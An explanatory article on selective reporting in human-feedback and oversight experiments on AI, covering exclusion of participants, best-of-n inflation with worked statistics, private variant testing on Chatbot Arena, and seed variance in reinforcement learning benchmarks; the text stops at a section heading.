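# Selective reporting in experiments on human feedback and human oversight of AI

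## Human-in-the-loop experiments and the choices behind a reported result

In a human-in-the-loop experiment, people's feedback or judgments are part of the method being tested. AI researchers run these experiments because people can often recognise good behaviour that no programmer can write down as a formula, and because people may have to supervise systems with more knowledge than they have. The results depend heavily on who takes part, since one person can teach a simulated robot well while another teaches it nothing. Before publication, researchers decide which people and attempts to include in the result. Selective reporting means reporting only some of the participants, runs, sessions or analyses in a way that changes what the result appears to show.

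### Three kinds of experiment

In some of these experiments, a person controls an agent's rewards. An agent is a program that acts in a game or a simulated world. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. Ordinarily a programmer writes the rule that assigns rewards. In the alternative that Zhang, Torabi and colleagues describe in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a trainer watches the agent perform the task and gives instant feedback on its decisions. The classic system is TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. A TAMER agent builds a model of the trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest predicted approval, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

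In other experiments, annotators only compare two outputs, or two clips of a robot moving, and pick the better one. Researchers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives every output a score r. They usually assume that the annotator prefers A to B with probability exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)), so an output that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. The agent trains against these scores after the annotators have finished. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning compared robot behaviours through two interfaces, for 21 minutes each, and the researchers checked which interface led to the better-trained robot.

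In experiments on oversight, a judge uses an AI system's help to decide which answer to a question is right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar science and technology before and after they read a debate between two copies of an AI model, each defending a different answer. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. For judges who instead dealt with a "consultant", a single model arguing for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

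### From recruitment to the graph

Suppose a laboratory has a new method for teaching a simulated robot arm to stack blocks. A trainer watches the arm and presses one key for good and another for bad. The laboratory recruits 60 people, each of whom trains the arm once with the new method and once with an older one. In the published graph, the new method's line is well above the older method's. The caption gives the number of trainers as 36, so a reader needs to know why the other 24 are missing.

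The first eight people took part in a pilot, while the researchers were still moving buttons around the screen. Leaving out a pilot is ordinary practice. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports an analysis of 480 people and states that a timing pilot of 40 and technical retests with four more were excluded. The practice becomes a problem when researchers haven't decided beforehand where the pilot ends. If the eight had taught the robot arm well, they might have been counted in the results. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) include this among the decisions that researchers commonly leave open until they have seen some data.

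The participants then do a practice round. Four of them cannot get the arm to do anything and go home, which leaves 48. Dropping them is a sensible way to save time, but the graph now covers only people who could already train an arm a little.

The researchers excluded five more trainers because their sessions failed. For three of them, the software crashed. For the other two, the arm got stuck against the table until the trainer gave up, and the researchers logged that as a technical fault as well. The crashes aren't evidence about how well the method works, but the method itself might have caused the arm to get stuck. If it did, the researchers removed a bad result from the data by classifying it as a failed session.

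Of the remaining 43, seven hardly pressed a key, and the researchers exclude them as inattentive. Such exclusions can be very large. In the human ratings for *Pander Score* (2026), a study of how far AI models defer to their users, only 45% of annotations passed both attention checks. Careless answers add noise, so there is a good case for removing them. But a trainer's inattention can be a consequence of what is being studied. For example, a person whose robot learns nothing for ten minutes has good reason to stop pressing keys. Excluding that person is close to outcome-based selection, which means keeping or dropping data according to the quantity the study measures, or something closely related to it.

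That accounts for the 36, and the remaining choices do not change the count. The laboratory has recorded every key press, so it can replay the feedback through its algorithm as often as it likes. It tries six settings of the new method and keeps the best, which is called tuning, but it runs the older method only with the settings its inventors published. The algorithm also makes random choices, determined by a number called the seed, so one trainer's feedback can produce a good robot on one run (a complete execution of the algorithm from its starting state) and a poor one on another. The laboratory does five runs per trainer and plots only the best. This practice, called best-of-n reporting, raises the line even if the method has not improved. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also used five training runs for each of its eight human raters, but it plotted every rater's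 average as a light curve and the overall mean as a dark one.

Last, somebody has to choose whether the vertical axis measures the height of the tower at the end, the average height over the session, or the time to the first successful stack. Such choices matter in real studies too. In Carro and colleagues' figures, debate beats consultancy by about 9 percentage points on accuracy afterwards, but by about 19 on the change from each group's starting point, because the debate group happened to start lower. They report all four numbers, so a reader can calculate both gaps, but a paper could report only the larger gap without saying anything false.

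Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that the cost of recruiting and paying people limits how many versions of an experiment researchers can try, whereas experiments on AI models alone cost pennies to repeat. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift estimates towards a number just seen. Across 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. In human-in-the-loop experiments, recruiting another trainer is expensive, but another run using a trainer's recorded feedback costs almost nothing. The cheapest variations to try are therefore also the ones that don't show up in the participant count.

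### What counts as selective reporting

Every point on the laboratory's graph comes from a real person who trained a real program, so none of this is fabrication. Selective reporting also doesn't require an intention to mislead. Simmons and colleagues blame ambiguity, arguing that when several decisions are defensible, people who hope for a result tend to sincerely believe that the most reasonable decision is the one that favors that result.

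In disclosed exclusion, researchers state the rule, how many people it removed and why, and ideally report the result with and without those people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of standards for trials that measure how AI access affects people's performance, calls for all of this. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) disclosed a rule that changed midway. The researchers had preregistered the study, meaning they filed a dated public plan before seeing the data. One attention check asked people to set two sliders to exact positions. Some participants reported that the slider might have shifted after they submitted, so the researchers accepted answers within two points of the target. They still excluded 66 people on that check and 52 on another. Loosening a rule after data collection has begun is a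 deviation from the plan, but the reason had nothing to do with the results, and the change was reported so readers can judge it for themselves.

Disclosure also lets the reader work out how a filter changed a result. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments in which people reported confidence of 85 or more out of 100, accuracy after debate rose from 61.3% to 75.0% in the pooled sample. The filter kept 27.6% of the judgments, so the discarded ones were right about 56% of the time, not far above chance. Carro and colleagues present this as a finding about confidence, and it is informative as one. If they had published only the 75%, as the accuracy of people who read debates, that would have been selective reporting.

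Publication bias occurs when whole studies go unpublished because of their results. If ten laboratories test a method and only the two with good results publish, the literature will be misleading even if both papers account for every participant. Simmons and colleagues concede that their remedy, fuller disclosure within each paper, cannot reveal experiments that nobody writes up.

### Flexible analysis and forking paths

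A few reasonable-looking choices can make a false result much more likely. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments with no real effect, starting from two groups of 20 random numbers, and counted how often a flexible researcher would still find a significant result. Choosing among two related measures and their average raised the rate from 5% to 9.5%. Adding ten observations per group when the first test was not significant gave 7.7%. Choosing whether and how to include a variable such as gender gave 11.7%, and running three conditions with the option of dropping one gave 12.6%. A researcher who used all four kinds of flexibility found a false effect 60.7% of the time.

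The researchers also demonstrated this with real people. Twenty students listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece, and according to their birth dates, those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (p = .040). Every statement in that summary is true, but the full study included 34 students and a third song. The researchers had also asked about a dozen questions, checked the results after roughly every ten participants, and adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the p-value was .33.

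Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that selection can affect a reported result even when the researcher ran only one analysis. They grant that most researchers probably don't fish, which means running many tests and reporting the best. More often, a researcher looks at the data, makes sensible decisions about exclusions and measures, and runs a single test. But with different data, the researcher would have made different, equally sensible decisions.

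Suppose a researcher in the block-stacking laboratory looks at the learning curves, sees that the two methods differ most at the end of training, and tests the difference there. If the gap had appeared early, she would have tested the early part instead and reported fast learning. Her chance of a false positive is therefore about the same as if she had run both tests and reported the better result, even though she ran only one and acted in good faith.

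Gelman and Loken defend criticizing researchers for analyses they would have run on different data, though they admit that it sounds unfair. They argue that a p-value is itself a statement about data that never happened, because it gives how often such a result would occur if the experiment were repeated with no real effect. Anyone who relies on a p-value therefore has to accept questions about how the data would have been analyzed in those repetitions. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, adds that even a complete list of the analyses performed would not be enough, for the same reason. I find no good answer to this argument for small, noisy experiments.

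They acknowledge that a few choices in the analysis change little when real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. An experiment with eight or ten trainers seldom meets these conditions.

### What one success can support

Whether a selection does harm depends on the claim. "People can train a robot arm with this method" might mean that someone can make the method work, which is an existence claim, or that typical users can. The researchers may also be arguing that the method beats an alternative, which is a comparative claim.

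A single success supports the existence claim but not the other two. If one of 60 trainers gets the arm to stack six blocks, then it can be done, even if the other 59 fail. Showing only the best trainer is harmless here, provided the researchers say they are doing so and luck could not easily have produced the success. Luck is a serious worry with judges. Someone who guesses on ten two-choice questions gets all ten right about once in a thousand tries, so the best of a thousand judges may have been guessing. With trainers, researchers also have to check that the arm would not have learned to stack without them.

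*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) openly selects human results purely by outcome. For comparison with AI agents, the researchers had 21 to 30 students play each game in a set and used the records of the top one, three and five players by highest score. This suits the question of how well a person can do, but it would be a bad way to find out how well people usually do.

A claim about typical users must account for failures as well as successes. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, write that it remains unclear how to design methods that adapt to feedback from different types of user, so nobody should assume that the next trainer will resemble the best one. Reporting every participant is necessary, but it does not make a narrow sample typical. In *UserRL* (2025), five doctoral students in computer science tested agents that had learned from simulated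 users. The researchers call the test preliminary and warn that other participants might produce different results, which seems to me appropriately cautious for five volunteers from one field.

A claim that one method is better than another requires testing both with the same people under the same rules. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the new interface produced the better robot in seven of ten sessions. A reader who saw only one of those seven sessions would learn nothing about which interface is better. Even the full count is weak evidence on its own, because if the two interfaces were equally good, the new one would still win at least seven of ten sessions about 17% of the time.

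Dropping sessions does not bias a comparison when the cause is unrelated to either method, such as a power cut. But a filter can change the result even when it is applied equally to both methods. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) used recorded feedback from 50 trainers and reported results for all 50 and for the 15 who scored highest on a cognitive test. With the top 15, their method for learning from a single trainer beat an earlier system, GUIDE, in all three games. With all 50, it fell slightly behind GUIDE in one game, a treasure hunt. The filter did not depend on the agents' results, but it changed which method won that game because the new method gained more from good trainers. Their second method, which pools the votes of reward models from all the trainers, performed well in both groups.

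The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of participants. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), debate has beaten consultancy in experiments where the consultant argued for the correct answer only half the time. An open consultant, by contrast, does not have to defend an assigned answer. The researchers knew of no public test with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten a modern frontier model in that role.

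## Reporting the best of several runs

The block-stacking laboratory ran its algorithm five times on each trainer's feedback and plotted only the best run. Selecting the best run raises the plotted line more when there are more runs to choose from and when their results vary more widely. Picking the best trainer, the best setting or the best version of a chatbot has the same effect.

### The expected maximum

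Suppose that results follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure each one in standard deviations from the average. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. About two-thirds of results lie within one standard deviation of the average.) Take two independent results, a and b. The larger one equals their midpoint plus half the distance between them:

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

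If two runs of the same method give independent scores a and b from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the better score is their midpoint plus half the distance between them. The midpoint is zero on average. The difference a − b is normal with standard deviation √2, so the average distance is √2 × √(2/π), and half of that is 1/√π, or about 0.56. A researcher who runs the same method twice and keeps the better result therefore gains more than half a standard deviation, on average, without improving anything.

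For larger numbers, note that the best of n results falls below x only if all n of them do. That has probability Φ(x)^n, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single result falls below x. Differentiating gives the distribution of the best result, and its average is

E_n = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ is the bell curve itself. A computer can evaluate the integral for any n.

| Results to choose from | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Chance of beating one run of an identical method |
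|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% |
| 19 | 1.84 | 95% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 96% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 98% |

If runs of a method average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, the best of five will average about 62. The first few extra runs inflate the best score the most. Going from one run to five adds 1.16 standard deviations, while going from ten to fifty adds only 0.71.

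The last column holds for any distribution without ties, not only the bell curve. If two methods are identical, five runs of one and a single run of the other are six draws from the same distribution. Each draw is equally likely to be the highest, so the method with five runs wins with probability 5/6.

### The best trainer on another day

Choosing among trainers is more complicated than choosing among runs, because some trainers really are better than others. A simple model of one person's result in one session is

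result = overall average + trainer effect + session noise

The trainer effect is whatever would carry over to the same person's next session, such as patience or a good grasp of the task. Session noise is everything else, including a bad night's sleep, a few mistimed key presses and an unlucky random seed. Suppose trainer effects account for 40% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) and session noise for the other 60%.

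If 19 people train once each, as in one of Knox and Stone's TAMER experiments, the best result should be about 1.84 standard deviations above average. If both parts of the model are normal, the best estimate of a person's trainer effect is 40% of the distance between their result and the average. The winner's next result should therefore be about 0.4 × 1.84 = 0.74 standard deviations above average, and the rest of their lead was luck. On the scale used above, the winner scored 68 and can expect to score about 57 next time, against 50 for a typical trainer. Statisticians call this drop regression to the mean, and it doesn't mean that the trainer got worse.

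The winner may well not be the best trainer in the group. Trainers' lasting abilities have a standard deviation of √0.4, or 0.63, so the best trainer should be 1.84 × 0.63 = 1.17 above average. Choosing the winner from one session each tends to select someone less able. More sessions help. If everyone trains four times and the researchers average each person's results, the best average should be 1.37 above the mean, and the same person should score about 0.99 above it in a repeat.

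The 40% is an assumption here, and researchers can't check it if each person trains only once. They need at least two sessions from each person to see how well the first predicts the second. Replaying recorded feedback with new seeds measures only the effect of the algorithm's own randomness, not how differently the person would have trained on another day.

### The top few, the best checkpoint and the best setting

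Researchers sometimes report the average of their top few results, which seems more cautious than reporting only the best one. With ten runs of a single method, the expected maximum is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected average of the top three is 1.07 above, and that of the top five is 0.74 above. Dropping the worse five of ten runs therefore inflates a result more than picking the better of two. It also makes the result look less variable than it is, because error bars computed from the top five leave out most of the spread.

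A checkpoint is a copy of the agent saved partway through training. Reporting the best checkpoint means reporting the highest point on a learning curve. Checkpoints from the same run tend to be similar, which limits the inflation. If the scores of any two checkpoints have correlation ρ, each score can be treated as the sum of a shared part with variance ρ and a separate part with variance 1 − ρ. The shared part moves all the scores together, so only the separate part contributes to the gain from picking the best one, and the expected gain shrinks to √(1 − ρ) × E_n. For 20 checkpoints with a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.84 standard deviations, compared with 1.87 for 20 independent results.

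Some of that gain may be real. Agents sometimes get worse with further training, so keeping the best copy is sensible. If the saved copy does equally well when the researchers test it again, they have a good agent, but they haven't shown that the method usually produces one.

A hyperparameter is a setting that researchers fix before training, such as how strongly each key press changes the agent's behavior. Choosing good hyperparameters is an ordinary part of developing a method, and other people can copy the winning setting, which they can't do with a gifted trainer. But the winning setting's score is still inflated. If ten settings are equally good and each gets one run, the winner will look, on average, 1.54 standard deviations better than it is. Averaging five runs per setting reduces this to 0.69.

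### Unequal numbers of tries

Inflation cancels out in a comparison only if both methods get the same number of tries and vary by the same amount. The block-stacking laboratory tried six settings of its new method and one of the old. If all seven were equally good, the new method would still come out ahead with probability 6/7. In general, when the methods do not differ, the best of n tries beats the best of m with probability n/(n + m). Unequal numbers of tries can also hide a real difference. If an old method is one standard deviation better but gets only one run, it will lose to the best of five runs of the new method slightly more often than it wins.

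*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this to leaderboards with many competitors. If n companies have equally good models and one enters k identical copies of its model, that company comes first with probability k/(k + n − 1). With ten companies, entering five copies instead of one raises a company's chance from 10% to 36%.

Reporting the best of several runs favors the more erratic method, even if both methods get the same number of tries. Suppose two methods have the same average score, but standard deviations of 10 and 20 points. The best of five runs will be about 12 points above average for the steadier method and 23 for the more erratic one. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) raise this problem for game-playing agents in *Let's Play Again*. They write that researchers most often choose the agent with the highest average score over several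 trials, and less often the one with the highest single score. Both rules inflate the winner's score, and the second can favor a more variable agent over a more skilled one.

The number of tries can also overstate the problem, since variants of one system tend to succeed and fail together. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how far the best of 27 related variants would have to lead a competitor before luck became an implausible explanation. The required lead was the same as for 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how closely the variants resembled one another. They warn against using the average resemblance in this calculation, because one odd variant among near-copies still adds a chance at a lucky score.

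### Fresh data or a stated number

The cleanest fix is to choose the winner, discard its winning score, and test it again. Luck in the first test doesn't affect the second, so the new score is right on average for whatever the researchers selected. Clary and colleagues recommend this, among other corrections, and point out that playing more games with a trained agent takes far fewer resources than training new ones. With human trainers, retesting means running another session, which is more expensive. Retesting also removes only the effect of luck, as the example of the 19 trainers shows, so the new score still reflects the trainer's talent.

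Researchers can also split the data they already have. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) did this with 14 automated tests of language models, using half of the tasks to rank the models and the other half to score them again. The top model's first score was off by 2.38 percentage points on average. A statistical correction that estimates the inflation in the top score by repeatedly resampling the tasks reduced the error to 0.73 points.

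Ranking many public entries also picks a maximum, so it can inflate the top score even when nobody hides any results. Xu and colleagues estimate that the leading score of 79.2% among 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was about 0.9 points too high. The top score on that test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

If retesting is impossible, readers can still make a rough correction when the researchers state the number of tries. If the researchers also report the spread, readers can subtract E_n standard deviations from the best result. They can also require a larger lead over a competitor before treating it as significant. The usual threshold for a one-sided test is 1.64 standard errors. For the best of 27 tries, the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by 27, which raises the threshold to 2.90.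 This correction is stricter than necessary when the tries are related.

When nobody has stated the number of tries behind a claim, Yang and Chen suggest estimating how many hidden tries there could have been without undermining it. For the top entry in one version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by automated tests, they estimated 13 to 17 under their simpler assumptions, and fewer once they allowed for errors in their own estimates. But hidden selection was a secondary problem on that leaderboard, because only three of the 394 leads between neighboring models from different developers were statistically significant even before any correction.

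The stated number of candidates has to include abandoned attempts, and the set of candidates has to be fixed in advance. Yang and Chen's guarantee no longer applies if a laboratory looks at its scores, then builds and tests new variants in response.

### Chatbot Arena and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The main real example involving human votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores using the formula researchers use to fit reward models, rescaled so that a model leading another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

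In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies had been testing many unreleased models on the site under code names, seeing the scores privately and publishing only the score they preferred. To count these models, the researchers collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had made it. They found 27 private models from Meta in March alone, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Another 16 on the site's image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, the company with 27 variants then made one public, and it ranked second.

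These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its maker. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. More importantly, the researchers couldn't see the private models' scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. They estimated the possible gain in two other ways.

The first was a simulation of model variants with an average score of 1200. The gain from testing 20 variants is about 50 points in the paper's text, but a summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from only 10. If the variants were independent and normally distributed, the expected-maximum calculation would imply a standard deviation of about 27 points for the first figure and 65 for the second. The simulation can therefore produce almost any gain, depending on how much the variants are assumed to differ.

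The second was a test on the real site, in which Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the operators that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were a little over 20 points in each direction. If these were the usual 95% margins, identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time, so chance could easily explain the gap. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. A gap that wide would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did like one version more than the other.

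### The operators' reply

Arena replied that, by its own analysis, the gain from 50 private tests was around 11 points after 3,000 votes and would fade to zero as new votes came in. It objected that the simulation's results came from an arbitrarily chosen spread, and said that the identical copies' scores differed by no more than the expected noise. That is true, but a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from this noise.

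Later work supports the operators' figure. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, multiplied the expected maximum by the noise in real Arena votes. In a sample with a median of 163 votes per model, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain 45 points. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so the projected gain falls to 10 points at 3,464 votes per model, the median when models first appear on the live leaderboard. The projected gain is 41 points if a single AI judge with a fixed prompt replaces the human voters, because that judge's quirks don't average out with more votes.

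But ten points can matter when models are bunched together. Hays and colleagues note that the top-ranked model on Arena won only 58% of the time against the model in 20th place. That is a gap of about 56 points, or roughly three points per place, so a gain of 11 points would move a model up three or four places. In their simulations, based on Arena's published scores from January 2026, entering one extra copy raised some models by seven places or more. The gains were larger in categories with fewer votes.

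The deeper disagreement is about versions of a model that really differ. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that the simulation does not separate these real differences from lucky scores, which fresh votes correct. They argue that a benchmark should help companies find their best version. Singh and colleagues answer, in effect, that not everyone gets this help. In another of their simulations, a company whose models are weaker on average overtakes a rival because it tests several versions and the rival submits only one.

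Each side is right about a different claim. A score based on fresh votes measures how much people like the released model, however many variants came before it, and that is what somebody choosing a chatbot wants to know. Somebody comparing two companies' ability to build models also needs to know that one company picked from 27 variants and the other had only one, which fresh votes can't show.

To be useful, fresh votes must also be on the model that people can use. After the release of Llama 4, the operators said that Meta's entry had been a version customized to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the publicly available version to the site separately. More votes on the customized model would have measured its popularity more precisely, but users would have learned little about the public one.

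### Changes to the rules

Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy. The operators replied that the rules had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, did publish a policy that month describing anonymous testing, with the results going privately to the company that supplied the model. Its passage on unreleased models doesn't mention testing several versions at once. The operators promised in their reply to state explicitly that this was allowed, and a later version of the policy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, does so.

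They also promised to change how scores first appear. The site had been listing models once they had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing, so votes that helped a company choose its winner could also count toward the winner's public score. Under the new plan, if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, the released model's score would be "provisional" until it had received another 2,000 votes after release. This is weaker than restarting the count at release, because a score that combines 2,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones keeps about half of the original luck.

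The April 30, 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the label "preliminary" more widely, to any score based on votes from before release. The label stays until the model has received enough fresh votes, though the policy gives no threshold. A company that offers early public access on the site must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it intends to release. Separately, Arena now shows a range of plausible ranks beside each model's position, which makes it harder to mistake a lead of a few points for a clear win.

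Singh and colleagues had asked for every tested variant's score to be published permanently and for a strict limit on private variants, for example three at a time. Hays and colleagues propose a rule that needs no such limit. Each company would rank its own models before the votes came in, and no model could receive a higher score than any model its company had ranked above it. A company that entered two identical copies of a model would have to rank one above the other. If the lower-ranked copy got lucky, its score would be cut to match the other's, so the extra entry would bring almost no advantage.

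Arena has adopted neither proposal. The more recent *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps the "preliminary" label and still allows companies to test several variants privately and withdraw them. It sets no fixed limit on how many variants a company can test and doesn't require anyone to publish the number.

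## Random seeds and chosen runs in reinforcement learning

Picking the best run inflates a result most when runs differ widely, as they do in reinforcement learning, even with identical code and no human participants. Researchers who train game-playing agents and simulated robots have argued about this since at least 2017, and people who train language models now do too.

### Why identical code gives different agents

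The seed determines the random choices made throughout a run. The program fills the agent's neural network with random numbers at the start, the agent tries some actions at random to find out what earns reward, and the simulated world may begin from a random position.

A reinforcement learning agent collects its own examples, while many other learning programs train on a fixed set. A small early difference between agents can therefore grow. Suppose one simulated robot happens to stumble forward in its first few attempts, while another lands on its back. The first gathers experience of walking and gets better at it. The second gathers experience of sliding on its back, and may finish training able to slide well without ever having learned to walk.

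Publishing the random seed doesn't show whether an algorithm would do well with a different one. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) make this point about fixed seeds in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, and add that a seed may suit one algorithm better than another. Graphics processors also introduce some randomness that the seed does not control.

### Ten runs split in two

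In the best-known demonstration, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah ten times with the same settings, changing only the seed. They used TRPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much the agent's behavior can change at each update. They then split the ten runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The two curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference between them was statistically significant in a t-test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016).

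A t-test divides the gap between two averages by the standard error of that gap. Henderson and colleagues describe theirs as an average over the whole of training, so it compared the two full training curves, not only the finished agents. The main text doesn't explain how they split the runs. In the supplement, they say that they split them at random and did the same with a second algorithm and a second simulated body. They don't say there whether they tried more than one split.

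The p-value understates how likely this result was. There are only 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so a random split will produce even the most lopsided division about 0.8% of the time, five times as often as the p-value suggests. The experiment shows that a convincing difference can appear between two sets of five runs of the same method, but not how often this happens.

Henderson and colleagues also listed how many runs seven papers by other researchers had reported. Two of the papers reported only their top runs. The 2016 paper that introduced the algorithm A3C reported its top five, and a 2017 paper on an algorithm called ACKTR reported its top two or three. The other five papers reported between three and nine runs. The two papers must have disclosed the selection, since Henderson and colleagues were able to list it. But the list doesn't give the total number of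 runs each paper chose from, which a reader would need to correct for the selection.

Other choices mattered as much as the seed. With the same settings, three public versions of TRPO scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah, so researchers could make a new method look good by comparing it with the weakest version of TRPO. The choice of task could also reverse a ranking. The algorithm DDPG averaged 5,037 on HalfCheetah against 1,255 for TRPO, but on a one-legged hopping robot TRPO led by 2,965 to 1,632. Henderson and colleagues say it would be unfair for a paper about DDPG to show only the HalfCheetah results.

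### How many runs a comparison needs

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often statistical tests find a difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. As a demonstration, they compared "Algo1" and "Algo2" on HalfCheetah with five runs each and found a significant difference (p = 0.031), although both were the same DDPG code. They then took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them and tested each pair. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gave a false positive slightly more than the intended 5% of the time. A bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, gave one about 10% of the time.

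An honest t-test on five runs is therefore not badly misleading about differences that don't exist. The larger problem is that it misses differences that do. Colas and colleagues work through an example with two real variants of DDPG. In a pilot with five runs each, the variants averaged 3,523 and 4,905 points, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The t-value was

t = (4905 − 3523) / √(1341²/5 + 990²/5) = 1382 / 745 ≈ 1.85

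For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the t-value threshold with samples this small is about 1.88. If the true difference is 1,382 points, repeated experiments will give t-values scattered around 1.85, and about half of them will miss the difference. Colas and colleagues put the chance of a miss at 51%. With ten runs each, the standard error falls from 745 to 527, the expected t-value rises to 2.62, and the threshold drops to about 1.74, which reduces the chance of a miss to 19%. These figures assume that the researchers knew in advance which variant should win. With a two-sided test, the chance of a miss is roughly 68% for the smaller samples and 31% for ten runs each.

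When Colas and colleagues compared the variants with ten runs each, the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0037). A laboratory that copies this procedure should fix the number of runs after the pilot and then start again with new runs. Simmons and colleagues showed that adding data only when the first test is not significant raises the rate of false positives.

The pilot can also mislead, because five runs often understate the spread. In one of the paper's examples, a laboratory with an unlucky pilot would choose 7 runs when it needed 17. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula requires, but few laboratories training large agents could run that many.

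### The Atari 100k case study

Agarwal and colleagues studied what researchers can learn from only a few runs. Their main case was Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which an agent gets only two to three hours of play per game. Most published results on it came from three or five runs. The team trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each on every game, then drew small sets of runs from this pool to see what a laboratory with a smaller budget might have reported.

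Papers usually summarized an algorithm's performance by its median score across games. They rescaled each game so that random play scored 0 and an average human scored 1, averaged the runs for each game, and took the median of those averages. This median varied a lot from one set of runs to another. Using it to establish that one algorithm was 25% better than another took about 25 runs, and establishing a 10% improvement took about 100. The median is also biased when there are few runs. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median from five runs differed from the median for 100 runs by 0.03, when SPR led its nearest rival by only 0.08.

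Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean instead. To calculate it, researchers pool the scores from every run on every game, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. Ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores, so the interquartile mean is the average of the middle 130. Very high scores on one game can't dominate it, as they can an ordinary mean. It also uses far more of the data than the median, which stays the same even if an agent scores zero on nearly half the games.

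The researchers pair the interquartile mean with a stratified bootstrap interval. For each game, a computer draws as many runs as the laboratory has, with replacement, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the interquartile mean of the combined sample, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Drawing within each game keeps easy and hard games in their original proportions. In the researchers' checks, these intervals were reliable with ten runs but too narrow with three.

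The new analysis changed some published rankings. In the original papers, OTR scored higher than DER (both are versions of an older algorithm, Rainbow), but the 100 runs suggest that DER may be better. CURL had also appeared to beat DER, but its score came from a procedure that involved taking a maximum over evaluations. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it came out far above CURL's published figure, so the evidence strongly favored DER once the two were treated equally. On other benchmarks, the analysis usually cast doubt on the published rankings rather than reversing them. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, one method presented as an improvement had only a 40–50% chance of beating its predecessor on a randomly chosen game.

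The interquartile mean discards the best and worst quarters of the scores. This resembles outcome-based selection, but it is defensible because the rule is fixed in advance, treats both ends alike and applies to every method. It does change the claim, however. If a method usually works but fails completely in a fifth of its runs, the failures all fall in the discarded bottom quarter, and the reader learns little about how bad they were. The interquartile mean is therefore the wrong summary for a robot that has to work every time.

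### The case against ranking algorithms

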